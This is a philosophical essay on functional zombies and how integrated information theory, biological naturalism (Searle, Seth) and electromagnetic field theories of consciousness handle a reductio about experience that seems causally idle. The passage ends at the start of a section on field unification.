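# Functional zombies in biological naturalism, electromagnetic field theories and quantum theories of consciousness

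## What a functional zombie is and how it is used against a theory of consciousness

A functional zombie is a being that has the same functional organisation and behaviour as a conscious person but no experience, and that could exist under the actual laws of nature. Nobody has built one, but several theories of consciousness seem to imply that somebody could. These theories hold that experience depends on a particular physical thing or process, called its physical basis. If a different mechanism could play the same causal role in the brain, a person with that mechanism would behave as usual but experience nothing. Critics think this implication could be the basis for a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that refutes a view by showing that it has an absurd consequence.

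Most of these critics have targeted integrated information theory, a mathematical theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed and his colleague Christof Koch has championed. But the argument relies on very little that is specific to that theory. Biological naturalism, which the philosopher John Searle made famous, ties experience to the biology of the brain. Electromagnetic field theories tie it to the field that the brain's electrical activity generates, and Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff tie it to quantum events in structures inside neurons. On each of these views, experience has a particular physical basis, so defenders need some account of a being that lacks that basis but still behaves like us. The account they need depends on how closely the being resembles us.

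### Experience, function and four kinds of duplicate

There is no agreed definition of experience in terms of its causes and effects, so writers on the subject define it by example. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2026) asks readers to pinch the back of the hand and notice the sting, to hum a tune silently, and to recall what thirst feels like. There is "something it's like" to undergo these, but not to undergo the early visual processing that extracts an object's shape from the light on the retina. If "pain" were instead defined as the state that tissue damage causes and that makes people groan, anything in a state with those causes and effects would be in pain by definition, and the question of functional zombies could not arise.

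Mogensen (2024), in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, counts two physical systems as sharing a functional organisation if one can divide each into components so that the same causal dependencies link inputs, internal states and outputs. The components can be made of different materials. The level of detail matters, however, because a great many things share an organisation when described coarsely enough. Mogensen therefore asks for a description detailed enough that systems sharing the organisation have exactly the same behavioural capacities, and for the two systems to be in corresponding states at the relevant times.

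A woman, Anna, has a toothache. A decayed molar irritates a nerve, signals reach her brain, and she winces and tells her dentist that the tooth throbs and that cold water makes it worse. She also feels pain. A copy of Anna can match her more or less closely.

A behavioural duplicate gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, whatever happens inside it. A duplicate of Anna would wince whenever she would and answer all the dentist's questions as she would. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, describe how to construct a behavioural duplicate in theory. A feedforward network, in which signals run in only one direction, can approximate the input-output behaviour of any neural network with feedback loops over a limited number of time steps, though it usually needs many more units.

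A functional duplicate at the level of neurons also has to match Anna's internal workings. For every neuron in her head, it has a component that receives and sends the same signals at the same moments. The component might be a silicon chip. In a thought experiment that goes back to the philosopher Ned Block, it is a tiny person, and in one version each of these people has a phone and does the signalling of a single neuron. The bad tooth therefore leads to the complaint through the same sequence of signals as in Anna.

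A digital simulation can model the brain in more detail than the chips do, down to the biophysics of synapses and axons, by calculating the brain's states step by step on a conventional computer. It can also be given a robot body. The simulation stores the detail as numbers in memory, which a processor updates one after another. Whether it is a functional duplicate depends on whether a stored number can count as a component. Functionalists, who hold that mental states consist in functional relations, generally think it can, because every relevant interaction in the brain has a counterpart in the program. Much of the dispute over integrated information theory is about this question.

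The last case is a full physical duplicate of Anna, with the same atoms in the same arrangement and therefore the same tissue, fields and quantum events. A theory that ties Anna's experience to something physical in her implies that the duplicate is also conscious, given the actual laws of nature.

The zombie philosophers usually discuss is a complete physical duplicate of a person but has no experience. They dispute whether it is coherently conceivable and whether it is possible in some sense even if the laws of nature rule it out. A functional zombie differs physically from the person it copies, and the dispute is about whether one could exist in our world.

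People often confuse functional zombies with physically identical ones, but philosophers can take different positions on each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* entry, physicalists deny that a full physical duplicate of a conscious person could lack experience, but many accept that a merely behavioural or functional duplicate might. David Chalmers holds roughly the reverse. He defends the possibility of physically identical zombies in worlds with other laws but denies that our laws permit functional ones, mainly because of a thought experiment about replacing neurons one at a time.

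### Why integrated information theory allows functional zombies

Integrated information theory starts from features that every experience is supposed to have, such as unity, and describes what a physical system must be like to have them too. It does this in terms of cause-effect power, the ways in which a system's parts constrain the system's own past and future states. A quantity called φs measures how much of this power is lost when the system is divided along the cut that makes the least difference. If the cut makes no difference, φs is zero and the system is just a collection of parts. The theory's proponents call the set of parts with the highest φs a complex, and they hold that only a complex has experience. Another quantity, Φ, measures the total causal structure inside the complex and, according to the theory, how much experience it has.

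This recipe takes no account of what a system computes. The feedforward copy of Anna has a Φ of zero because none of its outputs ever returns to affect the network, and Tononi and Koch call such a system a "perfect" zombie. They argue that the digital simulation has only simulated cause-effect power, just as a simulated star does not bend space-time around the computer that runs the program. The computer itself has real cause-effect power, but each transistor affects only a few others, so Tononi and Koch suspect that the machine would break up into many tiny complexes. It would then experience "next to nothing" rather than nothing, since parts of the circuitry might have slight experiences, though none of them would be a toothache.

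That was only a suspicion in 2014, but *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) worked through a case small enough to calculate. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) presented the result again. The system to be copied has four binary units and forms a single complex with a high Φ for its size. The copy is a 117-unit computer of conventional design. Its data registers hold the four simulated states, its program memory holds the table of transitions, a multiplexer looks up the next state and a clock releases it. Each simulated step takes eight updates of the hardware. The two systems go through the same sequence of states however long they run, but the computer as a whole has a φs of zero and splits into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above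 6.

Neither treating gates or registers as single larger units nor changing the program fixes this. When the researchers had the computer simulate a different four-unit system, the new system's causal structure differed considerably from the first one's, but the computer's stayed much the same. They argue that the same holds for a computer of any size, because the bottlenecks that break up the 117-unit machine are part of its design. These are calculations within integrated information theory, so they establish what the theory implies but not whether it is true.

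Systems that implement the same function can differ in Φ even if none of them has extra hardware. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reproduces an example of three systems, each with three binary units, that implement the same function and have the same overall dynamics but differ in Φ because their units connect differently.

Integrated information theory does not require a conscious system to be biological, however. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to that of a natural brain would be conscious in the same sense as we are. Marshall and colleagues leave open whether neuromorphic hardware, which imitates the layout of a nervous system, would qualify. So if somebody built Anna's duplicate from separate chips, each with the connections of the neuron it replaces, the theory might well imply that the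 duplicate could feel a toothache. A theory that places the physical basis of consciousness in living tissue or in a field need not have this implication, because these theories differ in which zombies they permit.

### The reductio

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) is the closest published version of the argument that matters here. Tiny machines secretly take over from Tononi's neurons, one by one, until digital simulation produces everything he says. This "Twin Tononi" still defends integrated information theory and insists that he is conscious. Then he sees a scan that reveals the machines in his head. He can distrust the scan, deny that he is conscious, or drop his objection to functionalism, and Shanahan expects him to do the last. The real Tononi must reply that his twin is a zombie and is mistaken about being conscious. But what each of them says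 results from "isomorphic chains of cause and effect", and in Shanahan's view Φ plays no part in either chain.

With Anna in the chair, and B for whatever physical basis a theory names, the general argument goes like this:

1. Experience needs a physical basis B, and functional organisation does not fix whether B is present.
2. So a functional duplicate of Anna without B is possible under the laws of nature, and it has no experience.
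3. The duplicate says everything Anna says about pain and colour, for parallel reasons. Each internal step that leads her to say "my tooth hurts" has a counterpart in the duplicate.
4. So Anna's reports would have been the same without B, given a substitute mechanism to do B's causal work.
5. So B seems idle in explaining her reports, and the reports seem to be no evidence for the theory.
6. That is absurd, so the theory is false.

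The third step covers more than complaints to dentists. People also say that consciousness is mysterious and that no account of the brain seems to explain it. Chalmers (2018) stresses that these remarks are themselves human behaviour that needs explaining, and the duplicate makes them too. The argument depends heavily on the phrase "for parallel reasons", so the kind of duplicate matters. A merely behavioural duplicate may say "my tooth hurts" through a process quite unlike Anna's, in which case we learn little from it about why she says it. The argument is strongest when the duplicate matches her neuron for neuron.

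The fifth step makes two separate charges. One is about explanation: B looks like a passenger in the process that ends with Anna's words. The other is about evidence. Researchers find out which brain states go with experience largely by asking people, so a theory on which the answers would be the same without experience seems to undercut its own support. (The "unfolding argument" of Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, turns this into a complaint about testability.)

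In 1931 the philosopher G. F. Stout made a similar appeal to absurdity against epiphenomenalism, the view that physical events cause experience and experience has no effects of its own. If it were true, human bodies would have built bridges, spoken in Parliament and argued about materialism even if nobody had ever experienced anything. Stout found this obviously incredible. Shanahan tries to provoke the same reaction with a thought experiment. Suppose we torture Twin Tononi, wipe the memory, and restore the biological brain. Would anyone who believes the theory accept $10,000 for this? Shanahan suggests that nobody would. He is probably right, but the refusal is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, since a person who thought the theory very likely true might still refuse to risk an hour of agony.

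### Where a defender can refuse

A defender can reject the second step of the argument by denying that such a duplicate is possible. Mogensen notes that the laws of nature may sharply limit which materials can realise the organisation that consciousness requires, perhaps to neurons, glia and the like. In that case, anything organised like Anna also has B. An argument by the cognitive scientist Steve Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, supports this reply, though he does not intend it to. He thinks it arbitrary to suppose that consciousness depends on neglected details of biology while planning and imagination do not. If planning depends on them too, a machine without the biology would fail to match Anna's behaviour, so it would not be a functional zombie. Fleming doubts that this would settle the matter, because engineers might one day reproduce the missing biological function in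 silicon. Proponents of integrated information theory cannot give this reply, because they have themselves drawn up the wiring diagram of a small duplicate.

One can also accept the duplicate but reject the inference from the fourth step to the fifth, because a cause that could be replaced is still a cause. Suppose a hospital has a standby generator that starts the moment the mains supply fails. The mains power the lamps, even though the lamps would have been lit without them. Similarly, B may make Anna say that her tooth hurts, even though a substitute mechanism could have produced the same words.

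This only works if B has causal effects, and Shanahan denies that Φ has any. He can imagine a machine that calculates its own Φ and reports the result, and a low-Φ copy would correctly report that it is unconscious. But people don't measure their Φ before saying they have a toothache. A theory whose physical basis for consciousness acts on neurons is better placed to use the hospital reply.

Even then, the reply answers only the charge about explanation. In defending the more familiar zombies, Chalmers holds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his view, that Anna's direct acquaintance with her pain justifies her judgement that she is in pain, while her duplicate's judgement is unjustified. That may account for Anna's own knowledge, but the dentist, who hears the same words from both, still can't tell which of them is in pain.

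Finally, a defender may accept every step of the argument except the last and call the result odd rather than absurd. Tononi and Koch in effect do this when they propose testing the theory on healthy people, where we are confident about who is conscious, and then accepting its implications for strange cases even when they are counterintuitive. Shanahan also weakens the charge of absurdity, although he mocks the theory. He thinks functionalists face the same puzzle about how people can be certain of their own experience, because the brain has no more access to its functional organisation than to its Φ. If this puzzle refuted integrated information theory, it would also refute functionalism, its main rival.

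Some theorists now publicly accept this result. In their *Nature* article *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*, Seth, Block and Tononi (2026) separate intelligence from subjective experience and conclude that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. Fleming objects that they define intelligence as "doing, or performing functions", so that any capacity a psychologist could measure, including self-monitoring, counts as more intelligence and never as a sign of experience. He complains that this settles the matter by argument before any experiment can. His objection repeats the evidential half of the fifth step, and calling the zombie merely odd does not answer it.

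## Biological naturalism from Searle to Seth

Chapter 1 of Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) presents biological naturalism as the view that processes in the brain cause mental phenomena, and that mental phenomena are themselves features of the brain. On this view, pains and thoughts are as much a part of biology as digestion or cell division. Searle thinks any educated person should find this obvious. It is also compatible with functionalism, which he rejects, because a functionalist can agree that the brain causes pain and add that it does so by having the right functional organisation. Searle and the functionalist disagree about what it would take to cause pain in something other than a brain.

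### Programs and causal powers

Searle's best-known argument on this point is the Chinese room, first published in 1980. In his 1990 *Scientific American* article *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, he imagines sitting in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and an English rule book for matching symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he passes back answers that a native speaker might have given, but he doesn't understand Chinese. A computer running the same program would also have only the symbols' shapes and the rules, so he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding or any other mental state.

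This conclusion is narrower than people often assume. Searle says that machines can think, because human beings are biological machines, and he denies having shown that only biological systems can. He claims that brains cause minds, so anything else that caused a mind would need "causal powers (at least) equivalent to those of brains". In his comparison, an electric engine that drives a car as fast as a petrol engine does needs at least the same power output, but it can produce that power by a different mechanism.

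Searle thinks that no simulation has these powers, however detailed it is. Some kinds of thirst occur when a peptide called angiotensin II makes certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire, and a programmer could in principle simulate this down to the last synapse. But nobody can run a car on a simulation of burning petrol or digest a pizza with a simulated stomach, and he thinks it equally obvious that a simulated brain would not produce a mind. By this reasoning, a digital simulation of Anna in a robot body would complain of toothache without feeling anything.

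The comparison with digestion is not decisive. A simulated stomach does not digest any pizza, but a simulated brain in a robot body would send out all the signals that a brain sends to the muscles. Whether it would also produce pain depends on whether pain is more like digestion or more like arithmetic, which computers really do perform. The Chinese room argument is supposed to answer that question, but it concerns the meaning of symbols, and its conclusion may not apply to pain.

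A duplicate with a separate component for each neuron is a harder case for Searle. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland thought that the Chinese room argument didn't apply to brain-like networks, so Searle replaced the room with a gym full of men who speak only English and do the work of the network's nodes and synapses. None of them understands Chinese. The Churchlands answered that a large enough gym might have mental features as a whole, just as a brain does although no single neuron does. Searle agrees that this is possible but says it would have nothing to do with computation. So he claims only that copying a person's neural organisation doesn't guarantee experience, and he allows that some neuron-by-neuron copies might have it.

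### The silicon brain and the factory robots

In chapter 3 of *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle asks readers to imagine that their brain is deteriorating and that they are slowly going blind. Doctors implant silicon chips in the visual cortex, and sight returns. As the deterioration continues, the doctors add more chips until the skull contains nothing else. Searle describes three possible outcomes.

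In one version, the patient notices no difference, because the chips cause the same experiences and behaviour as the neurons did. In another, the patient's experience shrinks while their behaviour stays normal. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what the patient sees. The patient wants to cry out that everything has gone dark, but hears their own voice say, outside their control, that they see a red object. Eventually the patient has no experience left, and nobody else can tell. In the last version, the patient's mental life continues but their body gradually stops obeying them. The doctors, whom the patient can still hear, decide that the patient is brain dead and discuss unplugging the system.

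Some real patients are like the paralysed one. Searle mentions Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can leave people completely paralysed but fully conscious. No known patient behaves normally and feels nothing, and it is unclear how a doctor would recognise one. Searle claims only that nobody can rule out such a patient by reasoning alone.

Searle draws from these cases what he calls the principle of the independence of consciousness and behaviour. The brain's capacity to cause experience is distinct from its capacity to move the body, so a system could have either without the other. Most importantly for functional zombies, he extends the point to functional role. As far as the existence of experience is concerned, he writes, "behavior, functional role, and causal relations are irrelevant". The causal relations he means are those by which functionalists define a mental state, which link it to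 stimuli, behaviour and other mental states. His claim is therefore consistent with the weight he puts on the brain's causal powers, since it doesn't cover the brain processes that bring the state about.

A functional zombie has to be possible under the actual laws of nature, not just conceivable. The chapter's other thought experiment comes closer to meeting that requirement. A factory's robots are too crude for delicate work, so engineers who know enough about the electrochemistry of consciousness build robots with a low level of it. These robots do a better job because they can make discriminations that the old ones couldn't, but they are miserable. A research group then designs a robot with the same abilities and no consciousness, using hardware that they know will not sustain it, and the conscious robots retire. Searle calls this "a well-defined research project". He says it is science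 fiction, but the engineers in it work within the laws of nature.

Strictly speaking, the new robots are only behavioural duplicates, because Searle does not say how their parts correspond to those of the miserable ones. But the story and his remark about functional role together openly commit him to functional zombies. If surgeons replaced Anna's brain with components that stood in the same functional relations but lacked the relevant powers, he would say that she felt nothing, and he would not see this as a problem for his view.

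How likely he thinks such a being is in silicon is harder to say. He calls it "empirically absurd" to suppose that anyone could duplicate the causal powers of neurons entirely in silicon, although he stresses that this is an empirical claim and that the opposite is conceivable. What he finds absurd is the outcome in which the patient's experience carries on. If the chips could nevertheless copy what the brain does to the muscles, a patient with a full set of them would be a zombie. If the powers they lacked included some on which behaviour depends, the patient would simply start to behave strangely, and there would be no zombie at all. Searle's way of describing the cases favours the zombie. (Penrose parts from him here, because he denies that any computer could match human behaviour.)

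Searle is much more open to silicon in the *Scientific American* article. He writes that for all we know people might produce a thinking machine out of silicon chips or vacuum tubes, and he calls the question of non-biological thinkers "up for grabs". This doesn't contradict his statement in the book, which is about what he would bet on rather than what he has proved. But anyone who cites Searle for the view that silicon can't be conscious should cite the book and add that chapter 3 contains no argument for the bet.

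### Searle's answers to the reductio

Searle did not address the reductio under that name, but his views bear on both of its charges. On explanation, he holds that experience normally mediates between stimulus and behaviour, and that its evolutionary function is to control behaviour. On this view, Anna complains because she is in pain, while in the patient whose experience fades, the chips produce the complaint by another route. Similarly, the redesigned factory robots make the same discriminations as their predecessors, but without the consciousness that helped the earlier robots. Whether Searle is entitled to this version of the hospital reply depends on whether experience, as a feature of the brain, can cause anything that the neurons don't already cause, and philosophers disagree about that.

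In the silicon case, the patient thinks in horror that blindness is setting in, a thought the patient would not have had with a healthy brain. This fits badly with Searle's own theory. If brain processes cause thoughts, some neurons must be doing something new. But if the chips send the remaining neurons exactly the signals they would have received anyway, those neurons should behave as before. Searle could avoid the problem by letting experience fade without the patient noticing, but Chalmers bases an argument against zombies on how strange that would be.

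Searle denies that behaviour is our only evidence of other minds. He is certain that his dog has experiences, partly because he can see that its eyes, ears and skin are much like his own and play a similar part in causing its behaviour. He relies on the principle that similar causes have similar effects. Suppose neurophysiologists found a feature, x, such that people lost consciousness whenever it was removed and regained it when it was restored, and suppose monkeys and dogs had x but amoebae didn't. If snakes then turned out to have x and mites to lack it, Searle thinks we could reasonably infer that snakes are conscious and mites are not. So although Anna's dentist can't tell her from her duplicate by listening to them, examining their brains might reveal which is which.

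This is a serious answer, but it gives Searle less than he needs. He admits that similar causes are sufficient for experience but not necessary, so the method can more easily show that the dog is conscious than that the duplicate isn't. The experiment with x is also weak because removing x from a normal brain removes whatever x was doing for the neurons around it, and the person might lose consciousness from either loss. To separate the two, the experimenters would have to put in a substitute that did the same work, and then the person would report being conscious whether or not it was true.

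### Is "causal powers" a placeholder?

One could object that "causal powers" is a label for something unknown. Searle himself says that the requirement of equivalent powers follows trivially from the claim that brains cause minds, and that it doesn't specify a mechanism. It excludes any system that is supposed to be conscious only because of the program it runs. But an engineer who had built a working silicon brain could not use the requirement to find out whether that brain was conscious.

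Searle replies that finding the powers is a job for neurobiology. In chapter 1 of the book he lists synapses, receptors, glial cells, mitochondria and transmitter fluids among the places to look, and notes that thousands of people are looking. This is a fair division of labour. Doctors treated malaria with cinchona bark for well over a century before chemists isolated quinine from it, and they were right that this bark had a power that most others lacked. But they could check whether a patient's fever had gone. Searle's comparison with engines relies on a similar check, since anybody can measure an electric engine's power output. The two sides have no agreed way to check for experience in an unfamiliar kind of system.

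The gap also weakens his reply about explanation. Checking that reply requires knowing which of the brain's activities is the power and which part of the duplicate substitutes for it. Searle doesn't rule out that the power is just the way neurons signal to one another, in which case a neuron-by-neuron copy would have it too and would not be a zombie.

### Seth and the living brain

The neuroscientist Anil Seth has said much more about what the missing ingredient might be. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He uses Searle's term "biological naturalism" for the claim that only living systems, though perhaps not all of them, are conscious. He starts from what an organism must do to stay alive and allows that life need not be carbon-based.

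The case begins with predictive processing, a family of theories of perception according to which the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensory signals and corrects the guesses when the signals don't match. Seth holds that what we experience is the current best guess. The brain also makes predictions about the inside of the body, but these serve less to find out what is going on than to keep quantities such as blood pressure within the range that life requires. He thinks this difference in purpose is why emotions feel good or bad, while visual experiences seem to present objects in space.

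Individual neurons have to keep themselves alive too. Seth cites a 2023 study by Chintaluri and Vogels suggesting that some of the spikes a neuron fires protect it from a build-up of damaging oxygen compounds. If so, the same spike both carries a signal and helps maintain the cell. Living cells are "autopoietic", meaning that they continually produce their own components and maintain the boundary between themselves and their surroundings. Computers, like car factories, don't produce themselves. Seth uses the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how systems resist disorder, to argue that self-maintenance in a cell and prediction in a brain may in some physical sense be the same thing. He acknowledges that researchers still debate this step.

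Seth also repeats Searle's point about simulation in a more careful form. We could be sure that a simulated brain had experiences only if we were sure that computation is enough for experience, and Seth thinks people tend to assume this without arguing for it.

Seth is more guarded about zombies than Searle is. He separates intelligence from consciousness, as he also does in later work with Block and Tononi, and says in a note that the two are plausibly independent under the laws of nature. That seems to allow for a machine with every human ability and no experience. But he also suggests in the article that some forms of intelligence may depend so closely on living material that silicon will never match them. If Anna's way of noticing and describing a toothache is one of these forms, no silicon machine could take her place at the dentist.

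Seth distinguishes a weak form of biological naturalism from a strong one. On the weak form, experience depends on functional properties that only living systems can implement, such as very precise timing or the effects of continuous fields. On the strong form, which he leans towards, it depends on the living material itself. But he allows that the special properties of living material may turn out to be functions at a finer scale. If being alive is a matter of very fine-grained function, a sufficiently exact copy of Anna would be alive and could feel pain. If it is something over and above function at every scale, even the most exact functional copy could be a zombie, provided that some non-living material could implement the same functions.

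### Why should life matter?

Most of Seth's critics accept that brains differ from computers and ask why the differences should matter to consciousness. The review *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, on the blog *Meditations on Digital Minds*, collects several of their replies. In one of these, Leonard Dung reduces Seth's argument to two premises, both of which critics have disputed: that only living systems have a certain feature, and that consciousness requires it.

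Matthias Michel doubts that consciousness requires any of the features Seth discusses. He points out that sponges, bacteria and yeast also minimise free energy, and that people keep breathing under general anaesthesia. Fleming and Nicholas Shea object that Seth offers no test of whether these processes occur only when consciousness does. These objections don't refute Seth, because he claims only that life is necessary for consciousness, not that it is sufficient. But his claim lacks the kind of evidence we have that fire needs oxygen, which is that fires go out without it. Nobody has seen experience stop when self-maintenance stopped and everything else in the brain carried on, because in a living brain everything else soon stops too.

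The other premise is also open to doubt. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, thinks most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. According to the blog review, Schwitzgebel argues that a robot could be autopoietic. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered materials and concludes that we are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what could be conscious.

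The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith agrees with Seth about biology but would drop the emphasis on prediction. In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, Godfrey-Smith (2025) describes a male funnel-web spider that can spend decades in his den ambushing prey. Staying there minimises surprise, but he has to leave to mate. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea and never learn whether they timed it well. Successful action doesn't make the animal's sensations more predictable in either case, so Godfrey-Smith doubts that all behaviour serves to minimise surprise. If he is right, Seth loses much of the connection between staying alive and having experiences, and metabolism begins to look as if it keeps the animal alive without contributing to experience.

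This also matters for the reductio. Metabolism keeps Anna's neurons running, but it seems to contribute to the words "my tooth hurts" roughly as a power station contributes to an email, by supplying energy. A biological naturalist who wants Anna's biology to explain what she says about her pain has to show that this biology is part of the signalling itself.

### Can other materials do what neurons do?

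In *Multiple Realizability and the Spirit of Functionalism*, the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) disputes the usual assumption in thought experiments about silicon brains that a neuron receives and sends signals and a chip could do the same. Cao argues that neurons do far more than fire, and that evolution has made the brain's information processing inseparable from its metabolism. For example, ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, also acts as a signal between them. Astrocytes, which are not neurons, help regulate synapses, and the unit that matters may sometimes be a single branch of a neuron. A neuron also changes itself as it works, so a replacement that responded correctly today would have to change in the same way to respond correctly tomorrow.

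Nitric oxide, for example, acts as a neurotransmitter but diffuses straight through cell membranes. In Seth's account of Cao's argument, a silicon replacement would have to detect the gas, or a simulated version of it, at an unmanageable number of places. Simulating all the chemistry would also be difficult. Cao notes that it takes an enormous amount of computation to simulate even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond. *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022) makes a related argument based on the unavoidable trade-offs between energy and information.

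Cao is interested in what the laws of nature allow, which she illustrates with colour. The brain's greyish pink is not one of its functions, but probably no collection of green-looking materials could do everything a brain does. A green functional duplicate of a brain is therefore probably impossible in our world, and a silicon one may be too. Her claim is explicitly about functional organisation, not consciousness, and it is compatible with the view that anything organised like Anna feels what Anna feels. She is agnostic or even optimistic about building artificial versions of narrow abilities, because fewer of the brain's details matter to them.

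Godfrey-Smith, who credits Cao with influencing his views, questions whether the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes sense in a 2023 talk, *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*. If some process takes a millisecond longer in the copy than in the original, he thinks there is no answer to whether the copy is still "perfect", only degrees of similarity. If surgeons replaced neurons one by one, small differences in timing and response would accumulate, both inside the head and in behaviour, so he sees no reason to expect experience to stay the same.

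Chalmers replies that brains are noisy, so the same brain in the same situation might do any of a range of slightly different things, and a copy that stays within that range does as well as the brain could reliably do. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons also change how they respond through their own activity, so the rules the copy has to follow keep changing and its errors compound. Godfrey-Smith is probably right that a copy made of chips would soon depart from the path Anna's own brain would have taken. But her own brain would also have departed from that path if the noise had been slightly different, and nobody thinks she would then have stopped feeling pain.

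Godfrey-Smith needs a reason to think that the details that are hard to copy also matter, and he looks for one in the large-scale electrical rhythms that an EEG records. He describes an experiment in which Martyna Grabowska and colleagues showed fruit flies a large object and a small one flickering at different rates. Flies usually attend to the larger object. When the researchers used a reward circuit in the flies' brains to make the smaller one more interesting, a faster brain rhythm synchronized with its flicker. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that experience depends on such diffuse rhythms combined with signals between individual cells. However, the experiment links the rhythms to attention rather than experience. Other hardware might also be able to produce rhythms, as Godfrey-Smith accepts. He says an artificial system might not have to be alive to have experiences, but its hardware would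 have to be more like a nervous system than that of present computers.

### Which zombies remain

Searle's principle alone sets no limit on how closely a being could match Anna in function and still feel nothing. A biological naturalist who also accepts the arguments of Cao and Godfrey-Smith can allow that a silicon system might roughly match her and might be a zombie. But an exact match would need materials so much like neurons that there would be little reason to deny it experience.

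However, the reductio requires only a duplicate whose remarks about pain come about through steps that parallel Anna's, not an exact match. If some of the duplicate's signals arrive a millisecond late, but a chain of signals from the tooth still causes it to say that cold water makes the throbbing worse, the parallel is close enough to raise the same worry. Biological naturalists would have to show that the errors in any copy would disrupt the processes behind such remarks, and Cao and Godfrey-Smith show only that there would be errors. Because function comes in degrees, Godfrey-Smith could also reply that a slightly inexact copy might have a slightly different pain. He describes the change in experience during a replacement as "First a little, then a lot", which does not require the pain to vanish while the complaints go on as before.

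Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, divides biological naturalists according to whether they think a computer could match us in broad terms. Those who deny this don't have to allow for functional zombies, at least among familiar kinds of computers. But they have to say which ability consciousness requires and computers can't have, and most leading candidates, such as monitoring one's own mental states, look like things a computer could in principle do. They also have to hold that, if frogs are conscious, no ordinary computer could ever match a frog.

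Those who think a computer could match us in broad terms but still lack some fine-grained process that consciousness needs accept zombies. Schwitzgebel objects that they must deny that consciousness plays any important psychological role, since the zombie learns, plans and talks about itself just as well without it. This resembles the reductio's charge that the physical basis of experience is idle. He doesn't rule the position out, but he thinks its defenders bear the burden of proof. Searle, at least, could still give the hospital reply.

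Schwitzgebel suggests that Searle accepts zombies and Godfrey-Smith avoids them, though he adds that these authors are often ambiguous. Godfrey-Smith's case is debatable. *Minds, machines, and molecules* attributes to him the view that sentience depends on the fine-grained activities of living things, and that current AI will therefore lack it whatever its coarse-grained functions. On that reading, an AI system that matched a person in every coarse-grained respect would be a zombie.

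Even if exact copies of us are impossible in other materials, those materials might still support experiences of some other kind. Pober and Schwitzgebel, in *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, accept the point about exact copies and argue from extraterrestrial life. If there is only one technological civilisation for every billion galaxies, the observable universe will still contain about a thousand over its lifetime, probably with quite different chemistries. They think we would be claiming special status without justification if we said that only we, or only those made like us, are conscious. This is a problem for anyone who ties experience to neurons or to particular molecules, but less so for Seth, because the aliens would be alive and he accepts that life could take other forms.

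*Minds, machines, and molecules* argues that some computers, though not alive, could meet Godfrey-Smith's requirements for the scale, context and randomness of the activity inside a system. Molecular machines such as Brownian computers, which use the random thermal motion of molecules, resemble metabolism in all three respects and could be the basis of an AI system. So by these criteria, a copy of Anna running on ordinary chips might be a zombie, while one running on molecular machines might feel the toothache, even if both gave the dentist the same answers.

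## Electromagnetic field theories

Biological naturalists tie experience to something about the living brain, but most leave open exactly what it is. Electromagnetic field theorists propose that it is some part of the brain's electromagnetic field, which hospitals already record. Neurons matter because they generate the field, so other hardware could in principle generate it instead. *The Actor Framework for artificial consciousness* (2025) found 21 field theories in a structured search. The geneticist Johnjoe McFadden and the neurophysiologist Susan Pockett independently developed two of the best known around 2000. They agree about what experience is made of but not about what it does, and this affects which zombies their theories allow.

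### How neurons make a field

In *The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness*, Pockett (2012) describes pyramidal neurons as the most important cells in the mechanism. Each has a long branch, the apical dendrite, that runs up towards the surface of the cortex. When other neurons release transmitter onto the top of this branch, channels open and positive ions flow in, leaving the fluid outside slightly negative. At almost the same time, positive ions flow out near the cell body and make the fluid there slightly positive. The cell briefly has a negative end and a positive end, like a very weak battery.

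The effect of one cell is probably too small to measure. But pyramidal neurons stand side by side and point the same way, so if many synapses act at once, the negative ends overlap, the positive ends overlap, and the voltages add up. If the synapses act at different times, the total is much smaller. By contrast, most cells in the fourth of the cortex's six layers are star-shaped, with dendrites pointing in all directions, so their effects largely cancel out.

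Pockett thinks that spikes, the pulses a neuron sends along its fibre, contribute little to these fields, but McFadden thinks they contribute more. McFadden (2020) estimates in *Integrating information in the brain's EM field* that the disturbance from a single firing neuron extends over only about 80 micrometres, a region that holds at most about 200 neurons. The waves from several neurons reinforce one another and reach further when the neurons fire in step, and tend to cancel when they fire out of step.

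Both theorists therefore expect experience to go with synchronous firing, and there is some evidence that it does. McFadden cites an experiment in which monkeys pulled a lever when a red dot disappeared. In the early visual areas, slow changes in the local field correlated with whether the monkey noticed, but neurons' firing rates did not. He sees no obvious reason why synchrony should matter if neurons communicate only through synapses. But synchrony would matter with or without a field, because a neuron that receives a hundred signals at once is more likely to reach its firing threshold than one that receives them spread out over a second.

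### Why a field might unify information

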